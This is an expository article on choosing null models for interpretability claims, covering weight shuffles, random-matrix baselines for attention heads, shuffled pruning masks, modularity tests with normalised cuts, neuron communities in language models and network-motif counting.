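| Random rotation between heads | Both heads' singular values | Relative orientation, norm of each dimension | The heads line up better than randomly oriented heads of the same strengths |
| Random sign flips between heads | Singular values and the norm of each dimension | How the dimensions combine | The heads share more than a few large dimensions |
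| Re-paired heads | Each head in full | Which heads go together | This pair stands out among similar pairs |
| Training on scrambled data | Architecture and training procedure | The regularities in the data | Learning this task produced the structure |

### Relabelling neurons changes nothing

One kind of shuffle is no null at all. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If a researcher renumbers the neurons and moves both sets of weights along with them, the network computes exactly the same function:

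W_out φ(W_in x) = (W_out Pᵀ) φ(P W_in x)

Here *P* is the matrix that reorders the neurons, and φ is the nonlinear step, which acts on each neuron separately. The layer adds up the same contributions in a different order.

Relabelling the neurons changes only the labels on the graph of connections, so a thousand relabelled copies would all give the same value for any sensible statistic. Relabelling is therefore a good check for bugs, because a statistic that changes must depend on the order in which the computer stores the neurons.

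Permuting only the incoming weights gives every neuron one neuron's inputs and another's outputs, which breaks the function while keeping both sets of weights. This is a real null, equivalent to re-pairing for heads.

### One shared dimension

Suppose a writing head and a reading head in GPT-2 small each have 10% of their squared norm on the same residual dimension, and are otherwise random. Let *p*ₖ be the share of the writing head's squared norm on dimension *k*, and *q*ₖ the reading head's share. The expected squared composition score is the sum of *p*ₖ*q*ₖ over all 768 dimensions.

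If every share is 1/768, this sum is 1/768, and its square root is the usual chance level of 0.036. In the example, the shared dimension contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The other 767 dimensions split the remaining 90% evenly and together contribute 0.9²/767, or about 0.001. The total is about 0.011, so the composition score is about 0.105. The shared dimension supplies about 90% of that total.

An entry shuffle spreads each head's norm evenly over the dimensions, so its null distribution centres on 0.036 and the pair of heads appears to compose strongly. A random rotation leads to the same conclusion. If the rest of each head's strength is spread evenly over its other channels, squared scores under rotation vary by only about 3%, and the real squared score is 8.5 times their mean. But random sign flips keep the norm of each dimension, so their chance level is 0.105 and the pair looks ordinary.

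All of these results are correct. The reading head does receive what the writing head puts on that dimension, so the two are literally connected. But any other pair of heads that favours the same dimension would be connected too, so testing a claim that these two heads have a dedicated link requires the stricter null.

Shares below 10% can also matter. With 768 dimensions, a shared dimension holding 3.6% of each head's squared norm roughly doubles the expected squared score. With 4,096 dimensions, 1.6% is enough.

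Trained models do have residual dimensions with unusually large attention weights. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured the norm of each attention matrix's weights along each residual dimension, and flagged dimensions more than four standard deviations above that matrix's mean. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, they flagged dimension 1512 in the output matrices of all 32 layers, but in the query matrices of only three layers and the key matrices of two. They flagged dimension 2533 in the query matrices of every layer, the key matrices of 12 and the output matrices of 13.

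Dimension 2533 is the bigger concern for composition scores because it stands out on both the writing and the reading side. In this model, queries and keys seem to be affected more than values. 33 dimensions stood out in the query matrices of at least three layers, and 52 in the key matrices, but only one in the value matrices. By the same count, 44 dimensions stood out in the value matrices of the newer LLaMA-3-8B.

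Chance does not plausibly explain why the same dimensions recur. If the norms were normally distributed, a four-standard-deviation threshold would flag about one dimension by chance in every eight matrices of this size, and it would almost never flag the same dimension repeatedly. It is less clear how much these dimensions inflate composition scores, because Dewage and colleagues count the flagged dimensions but do not report each one's share of the squared norm.

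### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Singular values need a baseline too, because some directions in a random matrix are stronger than others just by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how much stronger. Take a matrix *W* with *N* rows and *M* columns, where *N* is at least as large as *M*, and fill it with independent random entries that have mean zero and variance σ². Square its singular values and divide by *N*. These numbers are the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N*, and for a large matrix nearly all of them lie between

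λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√*Q*)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√*Q*)², where *Q* = *N*/*M*

The law also gives the shape of the distribution between these edges. With σ = 1, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns. The largest eigenvalue fluctuates only slightly around the upper edge, so a value far above that edge is strong evidence that the entries are not independent noise of this kind.

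Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared this law with the spectra of trained networks. They retrained LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, and examined a layer with a 2,450 × 500 weight matrix. The law fitted most of the eigenvalues well, with an upper edge of about 3.5, but a few isolated "spikes" lay between about 5 and 25.

The spectra of larger networks were quite different. In the image classifier AlexNet, the law was a poor fit for all three layers that Martin and Mahoney examined, and adjusting both σ and *Q* did not help for one of them. The spectra had heavy tails, where the number of large eigenvalues fell off gradually, roughly as a power law, with no clear edge between noise and signal. Martin and Mahoney also fitted power laws to about a hundred layers from pretrained vision and language models, and more than 80% had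 exponents between 2 and 4.

Their baseline was a theoretical curve, with σ chosen by eye to fit the bulk of the trained spectrum. A shuffled copy of the same matrix avoids that choice because its entries fix the variance. Shuffling can also help explain a heavy tail in the spectrum. Extreme weights can produce one even when the entries are independent, if the chance of an entry exceeding *x* falls more slowly than about 1/*x*⁴. If the tail disappears after shuffling, it came from how the weights were arranged; otherwise, their sizes are enough to explain it.

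Later work does use shuffled copies. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues and count those clearly beyond the law's edge. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of digits for up to ten million steps. It memorised the images, later learned to classify new ones, and then gradually lost that ability. The shuffled matrices had almost no outliers in the first two phases, but outliers appeared and multiplied in the third. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) gives an average of about four outliers for a network of this type.

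Shuffling does not always turn a trained matrix into clean noise. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* identifies one possible cause, a rank-one perturbation, which is the outer product of two vectors. The simplest example is a nonzero average weight, which shuffling can't remove. An average of about 7% of the standard deviation is enough to push an eigenvalue past the edge of the noise spectrum in a 200 × 200 matrix, and 1.6% is enough in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. One enormous weight can have the same effect. Matched Gaussian weights keep the average but not the enormous weight, so comparing the shuffled and Gaussian nulls would help show which is responsible.

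*A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) distinguishes isolated outliers in shuffled matrices from smooth heavy tails in trained ones, since a layer can have heavy tails without outliers. *Diffract* (2026), which studies how language models' weights change when they adapt to a new domain, uses a randomised copy of each matrix to set the scale for its fits.

### Attention heads against the random-matrix baseline

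The Marchenko–Pastur law has to be applied with care to QK matrices, because they are products, and a product of random matrices has a longer upper tail than the law predicts for a single random matrix. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, therefore compares trained heads with simulated random products that have GPT-2's dimensions.

Its most useful statistic is the participation ratio, the effective number of channels a head uses, which is about 55 out of 64 for a random product. Most GPT-2 heads are close to that value, although some early-layer heads have a few dominant channels. Larger models have lower ratios relative to head size.

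The participation ratio is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares, which determined the spread of composition scores in the previous section. Random Gaussian matrices may therefore give roughly the right spread for the QK side of most GPT-2 heads. The risk of too narrow a null is greater in early layers and in larger models. The post does not cover OV matrices, so it answers only half of the question for Q- and K-composition and none of it for V-composition.

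The Marchenko–Pastur law can also be the wrong baseline, as it is for the attention matrix, which records how much each token attends to every other. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2025) proves that this matrix's squared singular values deviate from the law, so a deviation there is not a sign of learning.

Dewage and colleagues used the law to divide the singular values of attention weights in 11 models into a random-looking bulk and "outliers" that carry learned structure. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices had an average of 1,519 outliers each, out of 4,096 singular values, and these held 88% of the squared norm. The value matrices averaged 1,392 outliers, which held 79%.

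A purely random matrix would have nearly as many outliers. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value, and under the standard formula for the edge, their threshold for a square matrix is twice that median. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, about 31% of the squared singular values of a random square matrix exceed this threshold. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would therefore have about 1,290 "outliers", with 72% of the squared norm. The trained matrices exceed this baseline, but by much less than the raw counts suggest.

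The same problem affects their comparison between architectures. In LLaMA-3-8B, several query heads share each key and value head, which makes the value matrices 1,024 × 4,096. Dewage and colleagues found only 219 outliers in these and inferred that sharing heads changes how the model stores information about values. But their method would find only about 140 outliers in a random matrix of this shape, so the shape alone could account for the drop. They acknowledge that their noise estimate is approximate, but describe the difference as slight. Running the method on one shuffled matrix of each shape would have revealed the problem.

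Their ablations provide some separate evidence. Setting all the outliers in Mistral-7B to zero reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 81% to 26%, where guessing gets 25%. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values to zero in LLaMA-2-7B reduced accuracy by only 5 points. But the comparison uses two different models and matches the number of singular values removed, not their strength, so it mostly shows that removing the strongest third of a matrix does more damage than removing a weaker third. The bulk is also not all noise, since removing some of it from the value matrices alone in LLaMA-3-8B reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66% to 25%.

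### What the pruning masks contained

Pruning researchers faced the problem of choosing a null some years earlier. Pruning removes most of a network's weights, and a mask records which ones stay. By 2020 there were several methods for choosing a mask that applies from the start of training. SNIP keeps the weights with the largest estimated effect on the loss, and GraSP tries to preserve the flow of gradients. The lottery ticket method trains the full network, keeps its largest weights and resets them to their starting values. All these methods seemed to identify particular weights that mattered.

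Two groups tested this independently by shuffling each mask within its layers, which keeps the number of surviving weights per layer but randomises which ones survive. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that networks with shuffled masks reached the same accuracy as those with the original masks for all three methods. Accuracy also did not drop when they chose the masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data.

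They then replaced the methods with random masks, using a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet32, an image classifier. The unpruned network scores 94.62%.

| How the mask was chosen | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery ticket | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| SNIP | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
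| GraSP | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Random, fewer kept in deeper layers | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, nearly the same share in every layer | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |

The second-to-last row shows that choosing how much to keep in each layer is enough to explain the methods' advantage. All three methods beat the last row at every level of pruning, so a researcher who used only that baseline would conclude that they had found special weights. This weaker null destroys both the choice of weights and the layer proportions, so comparing the methods with it can't show which of the two mattered.

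Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, obtained the same result for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest weights. Shuffling within layers left accuracy unchanged or improved it. GraSP did equally well when they kept the weights it rated worst.

Shuffling a pruning mask can also fix defects in it. SynFlow tends to remove all the weights of some neurons. At the highest levels of pruning where pruning after training still matches the unpruned network's accuracy, SynFlow had removed 31% of the neurons in ResNet-20, 52% in VGG-16 and 69% in ResNet-18. Shuffling the masks reduced these figures to 1%, 0% and 3.5%. At still higher levels of pruning, shuffled SynFlow masks beat the originals in two of these networks, and Frankle and colleagues attribute this to the neurons that the original masks removed.

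The shuffle test can also detect structure where it exists. Frankle and colleagues point out that shuffling lowers accuracy for magnitude pruning after training. Su and colleagues found a similar effect for learning-rate rewinding, which prunes a trained network and continues training from the learned weights. With 90% of its weights removed, a ResNet32 pruned this way reached 94.14% accuracy. Shuffling the values of the surviving weights within each layer reduced this to 92.38%, about the same as for lottery tickets. A newer method, in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), finds masks that consistently beat their shuffled versions.

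Later researchers have paid more attention to how they shuffle masks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) compares three ways of doing so. It notes that shuffling over the whole network can leave weights very unevenly distributed across layers, and that a fair comparison has to preserve each layer's level of pruning.

### Nulls that keep too much

The pruning masks did contain useful information about how much to keep in each layer, but the shuffle preserved that information, so the comparison could not measure its value. If a pruning method's real contribution is its layer proportions, a null that keeps those proportions will always make the method look useless. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, measured how much each treatment changes the distribution of weights in a layer. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the average distance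 from the original was 0.015 both after shuffling within layers and after redrawing the surviving weights, compared with 0.048 for random pruning across the whole network. Shuffling and redrawing stay close to the original partly by design, and Singh and Liu do not claim that this closeness fully explains the unchanged accuracy.

Composition scores can fail in the same way. Suppose two heads use one residual dimension as a private channel. Random sign flips preserve the norm of that dimension in both heads, so the null scores are as high as the real one and the test misses the channel. The test cannot distinguish a private channel from a dimension that every head uses heavily. Comparing the pair with other heads might distinguish them, as might removing the dimension from one head's output and measuring what changes.

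Re-pairing has a different weakness, which is that it detects a connection less easily the more widely the network uses it. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, one previous-token head feeds several induction heads. Swapping one of these induction heads for another gives a similar score, so none of the connections would stand out against a null built from those swaps.

In the extreme case, a null preserves enough to determine the score. Let *A* be the writing head's matrix and *B* the reading head's. The squared norm of their product is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *B*ᵀ*B* times *AA*ᵀ. *B*ᵀ*B* and *AA*ᵀ record how strongly each head uses each residual dimension and how its uses of different dimensions are related. A null that preserves both matrices returns the observed score on every draw, so the standard deviation is zero and the empirical p-value is 1, however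 strongly the heads compose.

Most overly strict nulls are harder to spot, because their draws do vary. One check is to plant a connection of known strength between two randomised heads and run the whole test on them. If the test misses the planted connection, a negative result on the trained heads is little evidence that they are unconnected.

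## Are trained networks more modular than their shuffled copies?

Small image classifiers are often more modular than their shuffled copies, though usually by a narrow margin, and some kinds of network are far less modular than theirs. The research behind these findings is the most developed use of shuffled weights to test a property of a whole network's graph. It began with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which two later papers replaced. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks divide into groups of strongly connected neurons. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) asked whether such groups have distinct functions. Other researchers have since looked for modules in transformers, using various baselines.

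### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues build a graph from a network's weights, without using any images. Each neuron is a node, as are the input pixels and the outputs. An edge between neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of their connection as its weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter. The edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights that link them.

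A good division of this graph has strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a division falls short of this. For groups X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group *i*, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its neurons' edge weights, which counts each internal edge twice. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it. Lower values mean a more modular graph.

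An example network has inputs A and B, hidden neurons C and D, and outputs E and F. The connections A–C, C–E, B–D and D–F have weight 4, and the other four (A–D, B–C, C–F and D–E) have weight 1. If the network is divided into {A, C, E} and {B, D, F}, only the four weak connections cross between the groups, so the weight between them, W, is 4. A, C and E have total edge weights of 5, 10 and 5, so their group has a volume of 20. The second group also has a volume of 20. The n-cut is therefore 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4.

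This network looks like two clean modules, but it fails a shuffle test. Each layer has two strong and two weak connections, which can be arranged in six ways, so the two layers together have 36 equally likely arrangements. In six of these, the best division has an n-cut of 0.4, the same as the original network's, and in none is it lower. The p-value is 6/36, about 0.17.

### The shuffle test

Real networks have too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering to find a good one. They form the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* holds the edge weights and *D* is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge weight. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues tend to give strongly connected neurons similar values. Each neuron's values in 12 of these eigenvectors serve as its coordinates, and the standard algorithm *k*-means then groups nearby neurons into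 12 clusters.

They then permute the entries of each layer's weight matrix, cluster the shuffled network from scratch and record its n-cut, repeating this 50 times for each trained network. Reclustering gives each shuffled copy the same search for a good partition as the trained network. A trained network that has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies has an empirical p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02.

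Their multilayer perceptrons had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They also trained a small CNN on the same data and a larger one, VGG, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In each condition they trained five networks and measured them before and after pruning 90% of the weights. Some conditions added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or a penalty on the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). They downloaded six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies.

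The table gives a selection of the results.

| Network and data | Training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut, mean ± SD | Networks that beat every shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron, MNIST | No pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
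| Small CNN, MNIST | L2, no pruning | 8.05 | 10.25 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 ± 0.21 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1 of 1 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the ordinary perceptrons, but also that of their shuffled copies, because sparse graphs are easier to divide. Dropout widened the gap between the perceptrons and their shuffled copies. This was unexpected, since dropout discourages neurons from relying on a few other neurons, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* offers no explanation.

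The z-scores make the modularity look stronger than it is. The pruned MNIST perceptrons have an n-cut almost 10 standard deviations below that of their shuffles. But on average, 74% of a cluster's connection strength leads outside it in the trained networks, compared with 77% in the shuffles (the n-cut divided by 12, the number of clusters). A random division into 12 equal groups would give about 92%. ResNet-50's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations from the shuffle mean, but the share of connection strength leading outside a cluster differs by only half a percentage point. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and that description also fits most of the networks studied later.

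The results depend somewhat on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, most pruned perceptrons were still more modular than all of their shuffled copies (320 in this experiment), but with 2 clusters none of the 40 networks were.

### Networks that lose to their shuffles

Of the networks with negative results in the table, the pruned small CNNs are slightly less modular than their shuffles. The perceptrons trained with L1 and the VGGs trained without dropout appear much less modular, but mostly because their shuffles have extremely low n-cuts.

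A likely reason is that these networks have a few large weights and many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights across the layer, where they form small, nearly disconnected groups that spectral clustering can easily separate. In the trained network, the large weights may instead be concentrated on the neurons that contribute most to the output, forming one dense core. The shuffles' low n-cuts would then reflect how the weights are distributed across neurons, and the comparison would provide little evidence about whether the core itself contains modules.

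A stricter null would keep each neuron's total connection strength as well as the layer's set of weights. The standard shuffle keeps only the set of weights, so differences in total strength between neurons can make the trained network look more or less modular than it is, compared with its shuffled copies.

Some networks trained with L2 regularisation also had islands, small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest, which gave them near-zero n-cuts. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, reasoning that a near-zero score was weak evidence about the bulk of the network.

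The earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used 4 clusters, 320 shuffles per network and 10 networks per condition. Of the 10 perceptrons trained on a simplified CIFAR-10 without dropout, one was more modular than all its shuffled copies and five were less modular than all of theirs. With dropout, nine out of 10 were more modular than all their shuffled copies.

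### Keeping the zeros in place

When pruning has set 90% of a network's weights to zero, an ordinary shuffle moves the zeros as well as the remaining weights. The trained network could therefore be more modular than its shuffled copies because pruning cut connections between modules, even if the sizes of the remaining weights were irrelevant.

Filan and colleagues tested this by shuffling only the nonzero weights and leaving the zeros in place. Their pruned perceptrons still had lower n-cuts than these copies, meaning they were more modular, so the sizes of the surviving weights matter. The pattern of removed connections matters too, because these copies were more modular than ordinary shuffles, especially for networks trained with dropout.

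Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested both versions of the shuffle on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. The paper subtracted the original's n-cut from the shuffles' mean n-cut, using the graphs of the MLP blocks. With the ordinary shuffle, this gap was 0.27 before pruning, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. At 70%, keeping the zeros in place reduced the gap to 0.33, only slightly above that of the unpruned model. Pruning therefore makes this transformer's weights more modular when judged against the ordinary shuffle, but most of the increase comes from which weights pruning removed.

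### Does learning produce the clusters?

A trained network could be more modular than its shuffles even if its clusters were unrelated to the task, because the optimiser might produce clusters on any data. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many for the networks to memorise. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 9.34, against 9.33 for their shuffles, and none of the 10 trained without dropout was more modular than all its shuffles. When they reduced the data to 3,000 images and trained for longer, networks without dropout memorised every label. All 10 of these were more modular than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Modularity thus appeared when the networks learned something, even if they only memorised random labels.

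They also tried a task that should favour separate modules. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. In the comparison task, both halves showed the same digit, and the answer was that digit. After pruning, the gap between shuffled and trained n-cuts was 0.72 for the sum and 0.11 for the comparison task. With clothing images, where the sums used the classes' numerical labels, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. The gap was larger for the sum with both kinds of image, which fits the hypothesis that parallel computations produce modules, although the difference was small for clothing.

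### Do the clusters have their own functions?

A shuffled network cannot serve as a control for function, because it no longer performs the task. Hod and colleagues therefore took their controls from the trained network itself. They split each cluster of neurons by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They formed some clusters from the network's weights and others from correlations between neurons' activity.

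First they removed each piece and ranked the drop in accuracy against the drops from removing random groups. They combined the resulting percentiles into a Fisher statistic, an average that gives extra weight to pieces that outrank nearly all their random groups. When the pieces were clusters found from the whole network's weights, the statistic was 2.54 in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and 1.50 in VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. The value expected by chance is 0.98, so both had a larger number of unusually important pieces than expected.

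But the average piece sometimes mattered less than a random group. Hod and colleagues also used an effect measure that equals 1 when removing a piece does as much damage as removing a random group. It averaged 1.21 in VGG-16, or about one and a half times the damage, and 0.68 in the CIFAR-10 networks, or about half the damage. So clustering can find a few crucial groups even when most of its groups matter less than random ones.

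Removing a cluster that specialised in certain classes should damage those classes much more than others. But in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method tested this way, the average difference between the most and least damaged class was smaller for the real clusters than for random groups. Hod and colleagues also tested for shared visual features by optimising an image to excite a whole group at once. In most conditions, these images excited the real clusters more strongly than the random groups.

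This last result is more informative for clusters found from weights alone than for those based on activity, since neurons that tend to be active together should be easier to excite together. However, the random groups match the clusters only in layer and size, so part of the difference could come from clusters that collect neurons with unusually large weights.

Pruning made the transformer's weights more modular but did not make its decisions simpler. To look for a functional benefit, Zhang extracted a circuit for the model's decisions about each of 100 image classes. In the unpruned model, these circuits contained 15% of the nodes on average. Equally faithful circuits from the models pruned with Wanda, the main method, were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

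### Communities in language models

Recent studies of language models often build graphs in other ways, and their baselines vary. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, linked the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small using composition scores. A null of randomly rotated heads would have produced a very dense graph, because 47% of pairs scored significantly above it. Wang instead compared each pair with others of the same composition type and layer separation, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges. The communities found in the graph therefore depend on the null used to select its edges.

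A standard search algorithm divided the graph into five communities. They were stable across ten runs, which is some evidence that they are real. But Guimerà and colleagues showed that such a search can find apparent modules even in a random graph, so rewiring the graph and repeating the search would be a more direct test.

Wang's evidence on function is stronger. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads. Freezing the community's outputs destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random tokens, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Part of this gap is expected, because Wang chose the community for its induction heads, and freezing those five alone destroyed 60.8%. A more informative control would freeze the five induction heads along with 25 random heads from matching layers. If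 that also destroyed about 95%, which other 25 heads belong to the community would matter little.

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) groups heads that are active together into communities and compares the effect of ablating a community with that of ablating five random sets of heads. The random sets match the community only in number of heads, so a community concentrated in an important layer could look special just because of its layer.

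Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They weighted the edge between two neurons by a z-score that corrects for how often each is influential, since two often-influential neurons will often influence the same prediction by chance. A community "explains" a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing the community's neurons substantially changes the prediction but removing almost all the layer's other MLP neurons does not. After "an", for example, one community of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel.

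The communities explained 10.3% of new prompts. To find out how much of this was due to chance, Shilov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they swapped neurons between communities within each layer. The swaps preserved each community's size and layers, and how often each neuron appeared across communities. In this experiment, the real communities explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%.

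The main conclusion holds against this demanding null, although the shuffled communities reached almost a third of the unshuffled ones' coverage. Some of them may have succeeded because they kept a single decisive neuron. Three simpler methods, which chose neurons by activation alone, explained 2.5–2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Without this baseline, their results might have seemed a modest success.

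Random groups can also support a negative finding. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compares the modularity of neurons that help process rare words with that of 100 random groups of the same size and finds no special clustering.

Other studies use "modular" in a sense that graph shuffles do not test. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that shuffling pretrained weights within each layer removed much of their benefit on an addition task and a task called Haystack. This shows that the arrangement of the weights matters, but not that it is modular.

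In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) base their case for modularity on how circuits for simple text operations overlap and transfer. The circuit for repeating a string also copied strings correctly 90% of the time, while the copying circuit never repeated one. Transfer like this is hard to attribute to chance, but overlap needs a baseline because large circuits share components by chance. Zhang provides one for the image transformer. In the unpruned model, the core of nodes shared by at least 90% of the class circuits was about 14 times as large as the core for random circuits of the same sizes.

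### Modules that are not made of neurons

All these tests look for groups of neurons or heads, and could miss modules that are spread across them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for parts of a network that one task needed and another did not. Their index is high when removing one part damages only the first task and removing another part damages only the second. In networks with the tanh activation function, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when the search could rotate the network's internal space, and to 0.47 when it could use more general linear transformations.

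A network could therefore appear no more modular than its shuffled copies in the n-cut test and still have separable functions. But a search over rotations has far more freedom than one over groups of neurons, so its chance level could be higher. Saha and colleagues evaluate the parts on held-out data, which guards against overfitting to particular trials. A placebo test would measure the chance level more directly by randomly dividing the trials of a single task into two pretend tasks, running the same search, and recording how high the index gets.

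## Do circuit graphs contain more feedforward loops than chance?

Circuit graphs contain many feedforward loops, but nobody appears to have shown that the number exceeds what the graphs' layers and hubs alone would produce. A feedforward loop consists of three nodes, A, B and C, where A affects C both directly and through B. It is a much smaller pattern than a module, and counting it requires only a list of edges, not the edge weights used in a normalised cut. Choosing the null model is harder, because when all edges run from earlier layers to later ones, feedforward loops are the only triangles that can form.

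### How biologists count motifs

The method comes from biology. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, counted how often each pattern of connections among three or four nodes appears in networks of genes, neurons, species, web pages and logic gates. Three nodes can form 13 connected patterns when the connections have a direction. A motif is a pattern that appears significantly more often in the real network than in randomised versions of it.

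Their null model is degree-preserving rewiring. The algorithm picks two edges at random, one from X₁ to Y₁ and one from X₂ to Y₂, and swaps their targets, so that X₁ points to Y₂ and X₂ to Y₁. It skips the swap if either new edge already exists. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, but enough swaps randomise most of the other structure. Milo and colleagues also kept each node's number of two-way edges when they tested three-node patterns. For four-node patterns, they kept the counts of all three-node patterns too, so that a four-node pattern would not seem unusually common just because it contains a common three-node one.

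Another way to build random graphs with given degrees is to cut every edge in half and pair up the loose ends at random, but this method is biased when duplicate edges aren't allowed. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues note in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"* that swapping edges samples such graphs more uniformly.

The table shows some of the results for feedforward loops.

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Real loops | Loops after rewiring, mean ± SD | z-score |
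| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene regulation, *E. coli* | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Gene regulation, yeast | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons, *C. elegans* (a worm) | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Electronic chip s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

Milo and colleagues suggest that feedforward loops help process information. In a cell, for example, a loop can respond to a persistent signal but not a brief one, because the indirect path takes longer than the direct one. Food webs, which carry energy rather than information, had fewer feedforward loops than their rewired copies. Milo and colleagues argue from this that motifs reflect the process that built a network.

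### Random growth can produce motifs

Two years later, Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) objected to that last step in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*. A network can contain more feedforward loops than its rewired copies for many reasons, and they built networks in which selection for a function could not be the reason.

They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to connect than distant ones. This procedure favours no particular pattern, but the network had significantly more feedforward loops than 2,000 rewired copies, and significantly more of the two four-node motifs that Milo and colleagues had found in the worm. Rewiring removes the effect of distance, so any pattern that depends on nodes being close together looks like a motif. The worm's neurons also tend to connect to nearby neurons.

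In their other example, a network grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to connect to hubs. When every edge pointed from the older node to the newer one, feedforward loops were always significantly more common than chance. When each edge got a random direction instead, they were significantly rarer than chance. Someone who knew only the test results would conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in the first network and avoided it in the second.

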